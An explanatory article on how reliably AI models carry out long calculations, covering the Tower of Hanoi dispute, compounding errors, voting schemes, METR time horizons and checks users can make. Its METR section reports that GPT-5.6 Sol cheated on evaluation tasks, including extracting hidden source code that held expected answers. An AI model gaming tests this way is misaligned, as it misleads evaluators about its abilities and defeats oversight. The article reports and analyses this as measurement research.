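If a model's error rate per step falls to a tenth, say from 1% to 0.1%, it can manage calculations ten times as long, but its score on a test of single steps rises only from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that short tests can therefore make fast progress look slow.

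### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that leading models failed completely once simple puzzles became long enough. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying actors and their agents across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

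The researchers made 25 attempts at each puzzle size with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write less intermediate work, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

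*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen also estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they produced correct ones at a very high rate, though he acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

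The Apple researchers dropped the impossible river puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version, but most of the failures remained. Hanoi accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the output limits and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. That may explain some incomplete answers, but not an illegal 40th move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. The models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

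Ordinary slips can explain part of the collapse. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A system that gets 98% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 53% of the time with five disks, 28% with six, 8% with seven and less than 1% with eight. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the system's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

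However, a constant error rate does not fully explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. With ten disks, it made its first mistake after more than 100 moves, but with 12 it made one within the first 50. If each move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake came.

The dispute produced good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long sequences of moves, even when they had the method. The evidence about whether they could reason was much weaker, because writing a correct program for 15 disks also requires a method.

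### Why errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues designed a test of execution alone. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named words one or more at a time and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both is 7. The model doesn't need to plan or recall anything from its training. Most of the models they tested without intermediate reasoning were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

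One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and found that the model did worse on later steps as that share rose. They counted a later step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so old errors carrying forward did not explain the drop. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models from the same Qwen3 family did not. At the 100th turn, the reasoning models were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones.

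Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that *p*^*n* also fits badly on arithmetic, list reversal and similar tasks. They propose that a model is slightly inaccurate in how it weighs the earlier parts of a text, and that these inaccuracies build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong symbol. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

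accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task.

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. An evaluator who measured accuracy only at 50 and assumed independent errors would predict 93% at 200. Evaluators should therefore test a system on calculations as long as those it will do in practice.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. They offer the formula as an alternative to the view that models' reasoning collapses on long tasks. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

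### Catching mistakes along the way

A person doing a long calculation notices some mistakes and goes back to fix them. If a system with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten of its errors before continuing, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the length of calculation it can complete correctly half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

Repeating each step and taking a majority vote can do even better. If three independent attempts are each right with probability *p*, at least two are right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.99, this is about 99.97%, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly from almost zero to 74%. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that the system makes every time.

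*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have a 50% chance of finishing without an error, a system must average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent, repeated the query until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that looked unreliable. The system finished without an error. This method requires a task that people can divide in advance into small steps with definite answers, such as filling in a mortgage table, and most research can't be divided this way.

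Restarting a model without its earlier work can also prevent old mistakes from causing new ones. *LEAD* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, the model repeatedly receives only the current position and continues from there. In the other, it does a single step with no history.

Some tasks are nearly impossible for a system unless it can work in stages. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of logic puzzles in a single answer and 30% over many turns, though the 30% figure comes from only 30 puzzles. With extended reasoning, it solved 27.3% in a single answer, so working in stages added much less.

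### How far newer models get

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. Models that had to answer without writing out any work, including some of the largest, could add no more than six.

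That last limit seems to have changed little. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the best models could reliably follow a chain of only five or six links without written reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the progress on long calculations comes from models writing out their work.

Newer models handle much harder steps, but their errors still add up. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) divides long command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% and 16%. Of the 90 tasks that all six tested models attempted, 29 were not completed by any model.

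In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, a strong model solved most of the short tasks but only eight of the 14 tasks with eight stages. A conventional program written for the purpose solved 13 of those 14, so nearly all were solvable. The model's result corresponds to a success rate of about 93% per stage. The tasks also require planning, so these results cannot extend the series that began with GPT-5's 2,176 additions.

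### Calculating in text and running a program

A model that works in text writes out every step itself, while one with a programming tool can write a short program and have a computer carry out the steps. The program does a million additions about as reliably as ten. Raju and Netrapalli say their tasks have no direct practical interest because models can easily write code to solve them.

Shojaee and colleagues defended forbidding tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. This is a good reason to forbid tools when studying how models reason. But an accountant deciding whether to trust a system with mortgage tables should test it with the tools it will have at work.

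A model working in text can slip on any line, whereas a program repeats the same mistake on every line, usually because the model misunderstood the task. Suppose someone borrows £200,000 over 25 years at 5% interest. If the bank charges a twelfth of 5% each month, the monthly payment is £1,169.18. If the model takes 5% to be the yearly total after monthly compounding, its program gives £1,156.28. All 300 lines are then wrong, yet they agree with one another and the debt ends at exactly zero.

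An evaluator testing calculation in text therefore needs long problems. If the model has a programming tool, each calculation can be short, but the evaluator needs many problems that differ in wording and conventions and leave out some information. Calculation in text is still worth testing when the user has no programming tool, or when each step takes some judgement, such as deciding which small terms to drop from an equation. Sinha and colleagues add that a model must choose and call its tools reliably.

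### Calculations in mathematics and physics

Nicholson reports that Tao now gives AI systems long but routine calculations. At a conference on mathematics and theoretical physics in March 2026, Tao said that in these fields AI "saves more time than it wastes". This is one expert's judgement, given without an error rate.

AI systems can use methods that people avoid because they take too much work. Abouzaid told Scientific American that one AI solution in First Proof's June test followed a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. A system that does such work adequately can be useful without having any new ideas.

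A calculation in particle physics followed a similar course. In February 2026 Lupsasca, who had tested GPT-5 Pro on black holes, published *Single-Minus Gluon Tree Amplitudes Are Nonzero* with four colleagues, including Weil of OpenAI. Gluons are particles that hold atomic nuclei together, and physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely a given collision is. The team had worked out certain amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model proved in about 12 hours. The team checked the formula against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and against a known rule for what happens when one particle's energy approaches zero. The result is a single success that OpenAI chose to publicise.

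### Checks that a user can make

Physicists often test a formula in a special case where they already know the answer. Nee and colleagues list such limiting cases, along with conservation laws and executable code, among the checks that make AI especially useful in mathematics and theoretical physics. For the mortgage, if the interest rate is zero, each payment should be £200,000 divided by 300, or £666.67. This check catches many errors but misses any that have no effect in the special case. For example, a formula that wrongly assumes payment at the start of each month also gives £666.67 when there is no interest.

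Substituting ordinary numbers catches that mistake. At 5% interest, the wrong formula gives a payment of £1,164.33. If you work through the table month by month with this payment, about £2,900 is still unpaid at the end.

Substituting 0 or 1, the values people tend to try first, will not distinguish *n*² from *n*³. Two different polynomials whose highest power is at most 10 can agree at no more than ten values, so a whole number picked at random from 1 to 1,000 will reveal the difference at least 99% of the time. But substitution cannot show that the user has the right formula for the problem. Someone who misreads the interest rate will put the same wrong rate into both the formula and the table, and the two will match.

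Checking results against conservation laws also misses some errors. If a simulation of colliding balls ends with more energy than it began with, the check shows that something is wrong. But it misses an error that assigns one ball's energy to another, because the total is still correct.

The strongest of these checks is usually to solve the problem a second way, such as with another derivation or a simulation. The second method is unlikely to repeat an algebra mistake, but it can rely on the same false assumption, especially if the same model carries out both methods from the same description. In the mortgage example, reading the contract is the surest way to catch the wrong interest convention.

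### Sometimes and usually

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Comparing a model's time horizons at two success rates shows how much longer a task can be if the model only has to complete it sometimes rather than usually. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against human time, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the tasks allow tools, a time horizon does not measure how long a model can calculate in text. METR also does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task.

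On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released a few months earlier, as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. At 50% success, the later model could complete tasks about twice as long, but at 80% the length had hardly changed.

If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. The measured 80% horizon is shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again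 helps only with that last group.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although one would be more useful for work that nobody checks. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

#### Why the June figures are not robust

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon on this set rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of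 Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a second problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

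| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. This can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

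#### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR has since changed what it measures. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

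The trend may not carry over to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Routine calculation shares these features, so the November results are more encouraging for calculation than for work that depends on judgement. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.
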